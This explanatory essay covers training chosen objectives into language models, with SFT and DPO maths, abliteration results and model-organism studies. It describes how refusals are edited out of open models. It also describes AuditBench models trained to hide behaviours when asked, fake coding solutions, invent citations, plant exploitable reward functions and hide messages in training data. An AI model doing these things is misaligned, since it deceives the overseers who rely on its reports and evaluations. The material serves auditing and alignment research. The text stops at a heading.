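# Installing arbitrary narrow objectives in capable language models through fine-tuning

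## The orthogonality thesis and what removing refusals leaves unproved

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a very capable AI system need not have good or even recognisably human aims, and nobody can infer its aims from its intelligence.

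For years people could only argue about the orthogonality thesis. Researchers can now test it by choosing an aim in advance, training a capable language model to pursue it, and examining the result. Simpler evidence comes from the many people who have removed refusals from language models, so that the models no longer decline harmful requests, and found that the models mostly stayed as capable as before. This finding supports less of the thesis than it may appear to.

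### The thesis in Bostrom's and Armstrong's versions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. His deliberately odd examples included an AI that cared only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi for ever.

Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition lets him keep the thesis even if he grants the objection that a truly rational being would see that counting sand is pointless. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan faultlessly,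 and planning is what makes an agent effective.

Bostrom drew support for the orthogonality thesis from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act unless some desire is also present. If Hume is right, learning more facts, even moral facts, will not by itself give an agent new goals. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

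A year later, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong conceded that the thesis "taken literally, is false" and defended a narrower version. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not remain highly intelligent for long. Other goals are so complicated that the agent would spend its time checking what they were. Armstrong claimed that, apart from these two kinds of goal, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

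Armstrong then distinguished two senses of "can exist", possible in theory and possible for people to build. He argued that someone who denies the theoretical claim must accept that there is some goal for which no efficient algorithm could exist, which no reward-based training could produce, and which a highly motivated society with a million years to spend could not build into a machine. He thought these were extraordinarily strong things to assert. He was more careful about agents people could build, arguing that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals but saying that his arguments made this likelier without proving it.

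### Possible, easy and uncorrelated

Discussions of the thesis often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The orthogonality thesis proper is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky adds a strong form, which holds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. He imagines an alien who offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble thinking about how to make paperclips, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake should have none either.

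Bostrom noted in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that arbitrary goals are easy to build in practice, since a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible and still very hard to produce. He also expected simple goals such as paperclip-making to be easier to build in than human values. Armstrong regarded the thesis as trivially true of AIs that keep their goal in a separate component, where a programmer can swap one goal for another. Language models have no such component. The same billions of numbers carry a model's knowledge, its skills and any aims it has, and nothing marks which is which. Only experiments can show whether anyone can change the aims and leave the rest alone.

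The remaining claim is that capability and goals are statistically uncorrelated in the systems people actually train. Neither philosopher's argument supports this claim, though the word "orthogonal" suggests it, and it could easily be false even if the thesis is true. Armstrong himself expected particular teams to build the first AIs with particular methods, and to aim for a narrow range of possible goals. If every developer trains for helpfulness, a survey of capable models will find many helpful ones, which reflects what developers chose to train for.

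Training a chosen goal into a model bears most directly on how easy it is to give a capable model that goal. A clear success would also show that a model at that level of ability can have the goal, though critics dispute how well a fine-tuned model represents the agents the philosophers had in mind. It can show very little about whether intelligence and goals are correlated, because the experimenter chose the goal.

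### How developers train and retrain a language model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretrained model knows a great deal but does not consistently answer questions. Developers train it to do so in post-training, a later and much smaller stage. For a chatbot, this includes chat training, which teaches the model to reply as an assistant, follow instructions and decline certain requests.

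Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiology images. The researchers discussed below fine-tune chat models to give them an odd belief or a hidden aim. The safety report uses "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained. Researchers who install aims usually use the term for the model after chat training but before their own training. From here on, "base model" has this second meaning.

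Three training methods recur in this work. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated articles, memos and similar texts that present a chosen claim as true, so that the model learns the claim much as it learned facts in pretraining.

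Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on. The weights are stored in large grids of numbers. For each grid it modifies, LoRA trains two thin grids whose product has the same shape as the original, then adds that product to it. With thin grids eight numbers wide, LoRA can adjust all 16 million numbers in a 4,000 by 4,000 grid by training only 64,000.

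*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 comparison by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets but fell behind when there was more data than the adapter could hold. Experiments that install an objective generally use datasets small enough for adapters to match full fine-tuning. Adapter training also leaves the original weights unchanged, so a researcher can detach the adapter to recover the base model for comparison.

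### Refusal removal and its cost in ability

Refusal removal means changing a model so that it no longer declines requests, without giving it a new aim. The widely used version, called abliteration, edits the weights directly and needs no training on harmful examples. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026), Young measured its effects on ten openly available models, using 972 harmful prompts and an automatic judge to label the refusals.

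The original Olmo-3.1-32B refused 84.1% of the prompts, while a publicly shared edited copy refused 0.7%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 89.9% and 1.4%. Each edited copy's average score across five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding differed from the original's by less than one percentage point.

Removing refusals can do little damage to a model's capabilities, but it does not always go well. Young also produced 42 edited models under a fixed search budget, and their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Many of those edits left much of the refusal in place, and one method left Gemma-4-31B refusing as often as before. Averages can also hide larger losses on individual benchmarks. One edited OLMo-2 model, for example, lost 13.2 points on a coding benchmark. A corrected version of one method lowered Gemma-4-31B's average score by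 21.4 points.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller check, which compared six models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before and after the removal of refusal. The largest drop was 2.1 points, from 74.7% to 72.6%, and four of the six models scored slightly higher afterwards. As a control, an equivalent edit in a random place also barely changed the scores. So part of the reason ability survives is that the edit is small, which doesn't require any deep separation between ability and values.

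The practice goes back to a 2024 result. As Young recounts, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 chat models depended on a single direction, meaning one consistent pattern in the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. Later researchers have disputed whether one direction fully explains refusal.

Refusal is easy to remove partly because models learn it late. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 formed its internal representation of moral content during pretraining and kept it largely intact through chat training. The mechanism that triggers refusals was mostly new in post-training and only faintly resembled anything earlier. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted that mechanism, refusals on the test prompts fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgement hardly differed (0.73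 against 0.75). On this evidence, the edited model could still tell right from wrong about as well as before but no longer refused the test prompts. The same separation may not hold in every model, since refusal in the study's Llama model appeared to draw on moral content much more broadly.

Removing refusals can change other behavior too. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had edited and unedited models make a total of 21,600 predictions about whether a Polish share would rise or fall in the coming week, a task that never provokes a refusal. The edited models still followed the instructions but predicted a rise more often than the unedited ones, by 12.2 percentage points for a Gemma model and 7.4 for a Qwen model. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and clearly rose in Qwen. None of the models had any real skill at the task, so the shifts reflect a change in inclination,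 not in forecasting ability.

### A restraint has gone and no aim has arrived

The effects of a model without refusals depend entirely on who is using it. If one user asks for malicious software and the next asks for a defence against it, the model writes both.

Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, for example, ice cream is probably among its goals. The model with refusals removed fails this test for any particular outcome in the world. Its goal could be described as doing what the user asks, but chat training had already instilled that goal, and the edit only removed an exception to it.

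Avoiding harm was arguably one of the model's goals, so removing refusals changed one of its goals without changing its ability. In that sense the result lends the thesis some support, since it shows that the model's ability does not depend on this one restraint.

But removing refusals can only produce a model that lacks that restraint. The orthogonality thesis concerns more or less any goal, so testing it means choosing a goal first and then getting the model to pursue it. The drift towards optimism that Fafuła measured does not test the thesis either, because nobody chose it.

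### Behaviour, belief, preference and objective

Anyone trying to give a model an objective has to define what counts as one, because training can put several different things into it.

A man who says "bless you" whenever someone sneezes has a behaviour, which can be nothing more than a response to a cue. A woman who thinks the chemist closes at six, when it closes at five, has a belief, which affects what she does only when she wants something from the chemist. Someone who chooses tea when offered tea or coffee has a preference, which shows when the choice comes up but may never lead them to go looking for tea. Someone saving for a deposit on a flat has an objective. They take extra shifts and skip a holiday, and if they can't get more shifts, they look for another way to raise the money.

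*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes three sets of trained models that fall short of the last category. The first set learned eight false facts about baking cakes, the second favours Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and the third mentions submarines whenever military matters come up. These are roughly a belief, a preference and a behaviour, and none of them requires the model to plan or to get round an obstacle.

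The categories can also be mistaken for one another. A model already trained to please people can seem to have acquired a new aim when it has only acquired a new belief about what pleases them. For example, it might praise users lavishly because it believes they love lavish praise. Correcting that belief would stop the praise without changing the model's aim.

A "model organism" is a model deliberately trained to have a particular trait so that researchers can study that trait. The term comes from biology, and Evan Hubinger's talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the work to giving laboratory mice a disease in order to understand it. The 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for the approach because there was hardly any strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as an AI system deceiving the people training it. Most model organisms were therefore built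 to study deception or test detection tools. Evidence about the orthogonality thesis is a by-product of this work, and the measurements the thesis calls for are often missing. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed eleven earlier projects and found that all of them reported how often the trained behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported a test of general knowledge.

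### What an installation experiment has to establish

For a reader judging one of these experiments, six questions matter.

1. Is the aim there? The model should show it in situations that were not in the training data, and more often than the base model does.
2. Is it an objective? A fixed response to a cue, or a new belief serving an old wish to please, can produce the same transcripts.
3. Did ability survive? If the model has become worse at reasoning or conversation, the experimenter has changed both axes of Bostrom's graph at once.
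4. Did it stay narrow? Training on one peculiar aim can alter conduct that has nothing to do with it.
5. Does it last? An aim that disappears after a little more training, or when someone rephrases the prompt, was perhaps never held very firmly.
6. Could it have been any aim? One success shows that one goal was available. The word "arbitrary" needs a range of goals, fixed before training, including some that cut against what the model learned earlier, and it needs the failures reported along with the successes.

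## Choosing an objective and deciding in advance what would count as success

An experimenter who wants to install an objective first has to define it precisely enough to count how often the model acts on it. "Make the model biased about patients" is too vague, because two people reading the same answers could disagree about whether the training had worked. The usual solution is to split the objective into a trigger, which is the feature of an input that should bring out the behaviour, and a reaction, which is what the model should then do.

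Wang and colleagues chose three biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up by accident. In multiple-choice questions, the model was meant to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, choose aggressive treatment if the patient was young, and choose a low dose if the patient was Asian. Checking a response only requires looking at which option the model picked.

Targets that show up in free text are harder to check. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge each response against a description of the target, so the wording of that description partly determines the result. A judge given the description "favours Russia" will count some responses that it would not count if the description were "favours Russia's interests in policy discussions".

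### Why one success rate is not enough

If the arthritis model diagnoses arthritis in nine women out of ten, it may have learned the bias, or it may now diagnose arthritis in everybody. To find out which, the experimenter needs a second set of questions with the same symptoms and options, in which the patient is not a woman.

The two sets of questions should differ only in whether they are about women. If the questions about women were also longer, the model might have learned to react to length, and the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

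This gives two numbers to measure. Let M be the model, x a prompt, and Y(x) the set of responses to x that count as the reaction. Then:

- r(M) is the probability that M's response to x falls in Y(x), when x comes from the prompts with the trigger.
- r_c(M) is the same probability when x comes from the matched prompts without the trigger.

Wang and colleagues call r the target-behaviour rate. The c in r_c stands for "counterfactual", because the matched prompts show what the model would have done without the trigger. Researchers estimate each rate as a fraction of a test set.

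In an invented example, an experimenter wants a model to recommend the train whenever a user mentions travelling with a child. She writes 200 questions about journeys, each in two versions, one with a child and one with a colleague. She then tests the base model and two trained models.

| Model (invented figures) | r, child mentioned | r_c, colleague mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
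| Model A | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Model B | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Model A is the better result by r alone, but it has learned an unconditional habit. It recommends the train to nearly everyone, and with 200 questions in each set, chance could easily produce a gap of four points. Model B has learned something about children, although it misses the trigger about a fifth of the time.

The base model recommends the train in 30% of the journeys without a child, presumably because the train is often a good choice. So the experimenter should want r_c to stay near 0.30. If the fine-tuned model never recommended trains to colleagues, it would have changed in a way she did not intend.

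A high r_c is a failure only if the objective was meant to be conditional. If the target is a model that flatters everyone, there is no trigger to remove, and the useful baseline is how often the base model flatters people.

### Setting the bar before training

Researchers save copies of a model during training and try several settings, so they end up with many candidates. If they decide what counts as success only after seeing the results, they can pick whichever candidate looks best and describe its behaviour as the target. Choosing thresholds beforehand prevents this. In the train example, the experimenter might require r to be at least 0.7 and r_c to be within 0.05 of the base model's rate. Model B would pass and model A would fail.

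Wang and colleagues set thresholds for both rates and kept only the candidates that met them, which left 163 models across the three biases. So their later comparisons of training methods included only models that had acquired the bias.

Success can mean that a model responds the same way in two cases, rather than that it does something at a high rate. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI agent to treat a harmless threat exactly as it would treat a harmful one. In their example, Bob lets an AI agent run part of his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the market. If the agent cared just as much about Alice burning $100, she could threaten to do that instead and be as likely to get her way, but Bob would lose nothing if she carried out the threat.

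The target was therefore for the agent to give in to threats to burn money as often as it gives in to ordinary threats, whatever that frequency is. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money.

The evaluation also included two kinds of control. In the first, someone threatens to do something that nobody cares about, and the threat should not influence the agent. In the second, the agent can stop money from being burned, but nobody has made a threat, and the agent should behave as it did before training. A model that passed only the main test might have become timid about all threats, or might have started protecting money even when nobody had made a threat.

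Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 brought the two rates much closer together than simply instructing the model did. It worked about as well as a procedure that used separate prompts to detect the threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond. But fine-tuning also had strong unwanted effects on some of the other tests, which the experimenters would have missed if they had measured only the target.

### The range of aims installed so far

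Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the broadest collection of installed behaviours, *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours and trained each into four separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available chat model made by Meta. They released the resulting 56 models so that other researchers could practise finding hidden behaviour.

The four versions combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it when asked. Half the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

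The behaviours fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Manner | Flattering the user; growing more and more peppy; promoting itself; encouraging emotional attachment; deferring to users who are wrong |
| Opinion | Scepticism about AI regulation; strong concern for animals, to the point of withholding information; defending the dignity of inanimate objects |
| Loyalty | A subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests; praise reserved for researchers at the AI company Anthropic |
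| Sabotage | Faking solutions to impossible coding problems; inventing citations on AI safety; writing reward functions with exploitable flaws; hiding messages about AI welfare in text it believes will be training data |

To measure how strongly a model showed its behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues had other language models write 50 scenarios meant to elicit it and hold a short conversation with the model in each. A judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10, where 5 meant that the behaviour was clearly present but not overwhelming. The model's overall score was the share of scenarios that received at least 5. All 56 models scored above the original Llama, and fine-tuning also produced the behaviours in a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B.

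This is good evidence that the same few methods can install quite different behaviours. The judge was told what to look for, so its scores may be too high, but the original Llama went through the same test. Scoring higher than the original is a weak standard, though, and with only 50 scenarios, a measured strength of 50% could be off by about 14 points in either direction.

The strength test also covered only scenarios that should bring out the behaviour, so it measured r but not r_c. The researchers evidently wanted the behaviours to be selective, because the example conversations included borderline cases where the model should behave normally. However, the strength scores do not show whether the behaviours were selective.

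The models were also playing a character. They were trained to behave this way as PRISM-4, and the testers began by telling them that they were PRISM-4, so a critic could reasonably say that the aims belong to the character rather than to the model. This objection is weaker for a model that shows its aim without being reminded who it is meant to be.

### A model that praises only Anthropic researchers

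The model that favours Anthropic researchers, giving them only positive feedback and treating everyone else normally, shows why the choice of control matters. Someone who read only its conversations with Anthropic staff would conclude that it flatters everyone.

An experimenter who claims a narrow trigger needs controls that closely resemble it. Removing any mention of an employer would show whether the model reacts to affiliation, but not whether it reacts to Anthropic, to AI companies in general, or to any user who claims to be an expert. Separating those possibilities requires versions of the same message from a researcher at another AI company and from an expert in an unrelated field.

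Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether an automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could identify each model's hidden behaviour. It rarely identified the favouritism towards Anthropic through ordinary conversation alone. They then gave it a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With the tool, it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

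The training method made a large difference to detection. The investigator's success rate, averaged across its tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on example conversations and given the more effective concealment training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so ease of detection is a poor guide to how firmly an aim is established in a model.

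Some behaviours were also much easier to find than others. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts but the deference to mistaken users in only 17. Deference shows only when the user gets something wrong, and an investigator may not think to make a deliberate mistake.

### Loose traits and goals that need planning

Most of these behaviours are loose traits, tendencies that a model can express in a single reply, so an experimenter can teach them by collecting replies that show them. A goal that needs planning is harder to specify, because the right action depends on its consequences, and the same goal can require opposite actions in different circumstances.

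Suppose the chosen goal is for people to plant as many oak trees as possible. When asked to divide a charity's budget, the model should favour whichever option would plant the most oaks. In a good control, an option called the Oak Fund would pay for office furniture, while a dull-sounding drainage scheme would plant a thousand oaks. A model that has only learned to favour the word "oak" would choose the Oak Fund. A control for this kind of goal has to change the consequences of an action while keeping the appealing words in place.

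Published work has mostly installed loose traits. The AuditBench model that encourages attachment comes closest to having a plan, since it is described as secretly wanting users to become attached and steering conversations accordingly. But the strength test used only two-turn conversations, which gave the model little opportunity to steer. The three medical biases are even simpler, since each is a fixed link between a type of patient and an answer.

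The most arbitrary objectives have also been the simplest. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) trained 50 copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. They were studying an internal signal that tracks whether a model is on course to succeed at its task. The target word produced the strongest signal in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

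Jiang and colleagues interpret the signal as the model's confidence in what it is doing, not as a measure of how desirable the word is. The experiment shows that researchers can give a model a pointless preference, but it provides no evidence that a model would make an extra effort to obtain a grapefruit.

A formula can specify a goal more exactly than a collection of examples can. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on choices calculated from economic utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. One function represented an agent that cares only about its own payoff, and another came from an economic model of moral behaviour. Each function determines the correct choice even in cases outside the training data, which fixes the definition of success in advance. However, the training data came from a single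 economic game in which the consequences are given and little planning is required.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, came closest to a long-range goal when they trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to maximise the total help it gives to all people over time. This goal is broad in scope, but it extends the helpfulness that chat training already encourages, so the work provides little evidence about whether a model could acquire an equally far-reaching goal unrelated to people.

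Researchers can also assign a long-range goal in the prompt. Some scenarios in *SchemeArena* (2026), for example, give an AI agent a long-term objective beyond its immediate task. This is useful for studying what an agent does in pursuit of a goal. But the agent has no reason to pursue the goal except that it was instructed to, so this is not a final goal in Bostrom's sense.

No published experiment appears to have trained a goal that is both long-range and alien, such as counting grains of sand, into a capable language model. The money-burning experiment comes close in content, since burned money does Bob no harm, but its designers deliberately limited the concern to threats and did not want the agent to prevent money from being burned at other times. The AuditBench models have a strange enough value, defending the dignity of inanimate objects, but they express it through what they say in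 conversation.

This gap has practical causes. For studying deception or testing detection tools, a secret loyalty is more useful than an interest in counting grains of sand. Training data for an alien goal is also hard to produce. Few ordinary conversations affect how many grains get counted, so the experimenter would have to invent situations that do and work out the best action in each. Even then, a model might pursue the goal only to please whoever was grading it. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, it is not yet clear how to tell whether a model treats pleasing its grader as an end in itself or as a way to serve a longer-term goal.

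## Training an objective in with example responses and preference pairs

Capable chat models can act on a wide range of aims when prompted. The most common way to install an objective is to collect examples of a model acting on it under instruction, then train a model to do the same without the instruction.

### Moving an aim from the prompt into the weights

Suppose the aim is again to recommend the train to anyone travelling with a child. The experimenter would:

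1. put an instruction describing the aim in the prompt and collect a model's answers to many questions about journeys;
2. keep the answers that follow the aim and discard the rest;
3. delete the instruction, leaving only the users' questions and the answers;
4. train a model on what remains.

If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the experimenter also has to remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning.

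A training example pairs a parent's question about how to get from Leeds to Bristol with an answer that recommends the train. Nothing in the prompt explains the recommendation. Training can make that answer more likely only by changing the model's weights, and after enough such examples the model recommends the train to parents by default.

Researchers call this context distillation. An early description, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), contrasts it with training a model on the prompt itself. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt will expect 64 next, whereas training on that list makes the model more likely to write the list. Similarly, a model trained on the bare sentence "recommend the train to parents" might mostly learn to write that sentence. (SDF, which does train on descriptions, uses many varied documents.)

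In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a student learns from a teacher's answers. The two start as the same model and differ only in their prompts. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) counts the training as successful if the student behaves as though the text deleted from its prompt were still there.

Projects that install aims often use a different model as the teacher. Sheshadri and colleagues took their example conversations from a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet, presumably because an ordinary version would have refused to act out some of the behaviours. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used GLM 4.5 Air to teach three smaller models 11 personas, including a sarcastic assistant and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The teacher's prompt described each persona in about ten first-person statements.

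To see what training had changed, the researchers repeatedly asked each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so training on the same description had given quite different models similar preferences. The trained personas also held up better than prompted ones against messages designed to make the model drop them.

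This method can only install aims that some model can already act out. That limitation matters little for testing the orthogonality thesis, which requires changing the aim while ability stays the same. But the examples show how the teacher model plays a part, so if it misjudges how an agent devoted to oak trees would behave, the student will learn the same mistake.

### The SFT loss

SFT makes the example responses more probable. For one example, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is:

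L_SFT(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

- θ stands for the model's weights, or for the adapter's weights if the experimenter uses LoRA.
- x is the prompt, without the instruction.
- y_t is the token at position t in the example response. A token is a word or part of a word.
- π_θ(…) is the probability the model gives that token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response.
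- log is the natural logarithm, and Σ adds up the results for every token in the response.

Training averages this loss over many examples and adjusts θ to lower it.

Suppose the example response is "Take the train", and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their losses are 0.11, 0.11 and 1.20, so "train" accounts for about 85% of the total. Words the model gave low probabilities have the most influence in SFT, which is how a few examples can teach a new habit. For the same reason, the model also learns anything else unusual about the examples. If they all open with "Great question!", the model will learn to open that way as well as to recommend trains.

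The training loss usually excludes the prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, describes masking the system and user messages so that they do not affect the weights. A model can still learn about the masked messages. Sheshadri and colleagues computed the loss only on the assistant's messages, yet a model trained this way to favour Anthropic researchers learned to invent users who were Anthropic researchers.

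For a conditional aim, the data also needs examples without the trigger, in which the model answers normally. Wang and colleagues trained each medical bias with 1,500 questions with the trigger and 500 matched questions without it. They found that the matched questions helped the model learn to show the bias only when the trigger was present.

### The DPO loss

To install an aim with DPO, the experimenter pairs two responses to the same prompt, a chosen one that follows the aim and a rejected one that does not. In the persona experiment, the prompted teacher wrote the chosen responses, and the student, given no instruction, wrote the rejected ones.

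Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. DPO pursues the same goal in one stage, with no separate reward model. For one pair, its loss is:

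L_DPO(θ) = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

- x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one (w and l stand for "win" and "lose").
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
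- β is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each fraction compares the trained model with the reference, and its logarithm is positive if training has made the response more likely. The expression inside σ is the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model from the rejected response towards the chosen one.

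Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio an "implicit reward". The term can mislead a reader who is looking for objectives, because the quantity measures how the model's probabilities have changed. The formula would give every response an implicit reward even if the model had learned only a reflex and no objective.

### One DPO step with numbers

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen response, and about one-twentieth as likely to give the rejected one.

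The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. The next step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of this update is proportional to σ(−margin), here 0.38, so pairs the model already separates well have less influence.

| Situation | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | σ(−margin) |
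|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The step above | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both responses less likely | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Late in training | +10 | −20 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The third row shows a weakness of DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. Because a falling loss is poor evidence that the model has learned the objective, the experimenter also has to measure the target-behaviour rate. Maiya and colleagues added a small amount of the SFT loss on the chosen responses, which directly raises their probability.

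The main advantage of DPO is that the experimenter can write pairs of responses that differ only in their aim. If both responses open with "Great question!", DPO has little effect on how often the model uses that opening, because it doesn't distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. This advantage shrinks if different models write the two responses, because the responses then also differ in style.

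### Seven recipes for three harmless quirks

*The Model Organism Lottery* reports the broadest test of whether the choice of training recipe matters. The researchers installed the three quirks described earlier, about cakes, Italian food and submarines, in two small chat models with about one billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B.

Six of the seven recipes start from a finished chat model and train it with DPO, SFT on example responses, or SFT on synthetic documents, using the quirk data either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh builds the quirk into the model's earlier preference training. With some repeats and variations, the recipes produced 61 models.

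A model that mentions submarines more often is probably easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the recipes produced each quirk at similar rates. They measured the rates on 435 prompts per quirk. The OLMo models gave these results:

| Quirk | Original model | Trained models, all seven recipes |
|---|---|---|
| False cake-baking facts | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
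| Liking for Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Mentions of submarines | 20.7% | 72.9–80.5% |

All seven recipes worked, though the Italian quirk was weak. Even the strongest OLMo version favoured Italian food in only about one in seven answers about food. Some recipes needed very little data; for example, ordinary DPO installed the submarine quirk in OLMo with 368 preference pairs.

The researchers also tested for leakage, which occurs when a quirk appears in answers to unrelated prompts. On 1,000 general prompts per model, the average rate was 0.14% and the highest was 1.0%, compared with 0.02% for models without a quirk. These figures exclude the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, which leaked up to 2.0%. The researchers left that group out of their main comparison because some of its models revealed the quirk in ordinary output.

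Low leakage on general prompts shows that the models do not bring up submarines at random. The leakage test is a weaker check than the matched prompts described earlier, because the general prompts were far from the trigger. For example, a question about cargo shipping would be a harder test of the submarine quirk than a request for a bedtime story.

Prompting a model to show the quirk, without training it, gave much less precise control. Prompted models leaked the quirk on 1.5% to 12.5% of the general prompts, even after the researchers had revised the instructions. Some of the instructions included several hundred words about when not to mention the subject.

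### Building the quirk into the original training

OLMo's entire training process and data are public, so the researchers could take the model from before its DPO stage and repeat that stage with a modified dataset. The original dataset contained about 378,000 preference pairs, and they altered or added less than 2.5%.

For the Italian quirk, a language model rewrote the chosen response in about 1.2% of the pairs to mention Italian food. The submarine quirk used pairs adapted from other datasets, and the cake quirk used newly written pairs in which the two responses differed by one false fact. For Gemma, the researchers approximated the procedure by adding a stage of OLMo's preference training to the finished model.

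This recipe is closer to how a commercial model might accidentally acquire an unwanted trait, from a small part of a large and varied dataset while it is still learning everything else. Most experiments instead fine-tune a finished model briefly on one subject. Cloud and Slocum point out in *narrow finetuning is different* that the loss in such fine-tuning doesn't measure most of what the model does, so training doesn't correct odd changes in the rest of its behaviour. When the quirk data is mixed into the original training, more than 97% of the pairs still teach ordinary behaviour.

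Concentrated training also leaves detectable traces in a model's internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues compared this activity before and after such training, as the models read the first few tokens of random text. They could recover the general content of the training data from the differences.

The more realistic recipe took about four hours on four high-end processors, while the others took about half an hour on one. It is still an approximation because it changes only one stage of training and the altered responses are still artificial.

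### Equal behaviour, different internals

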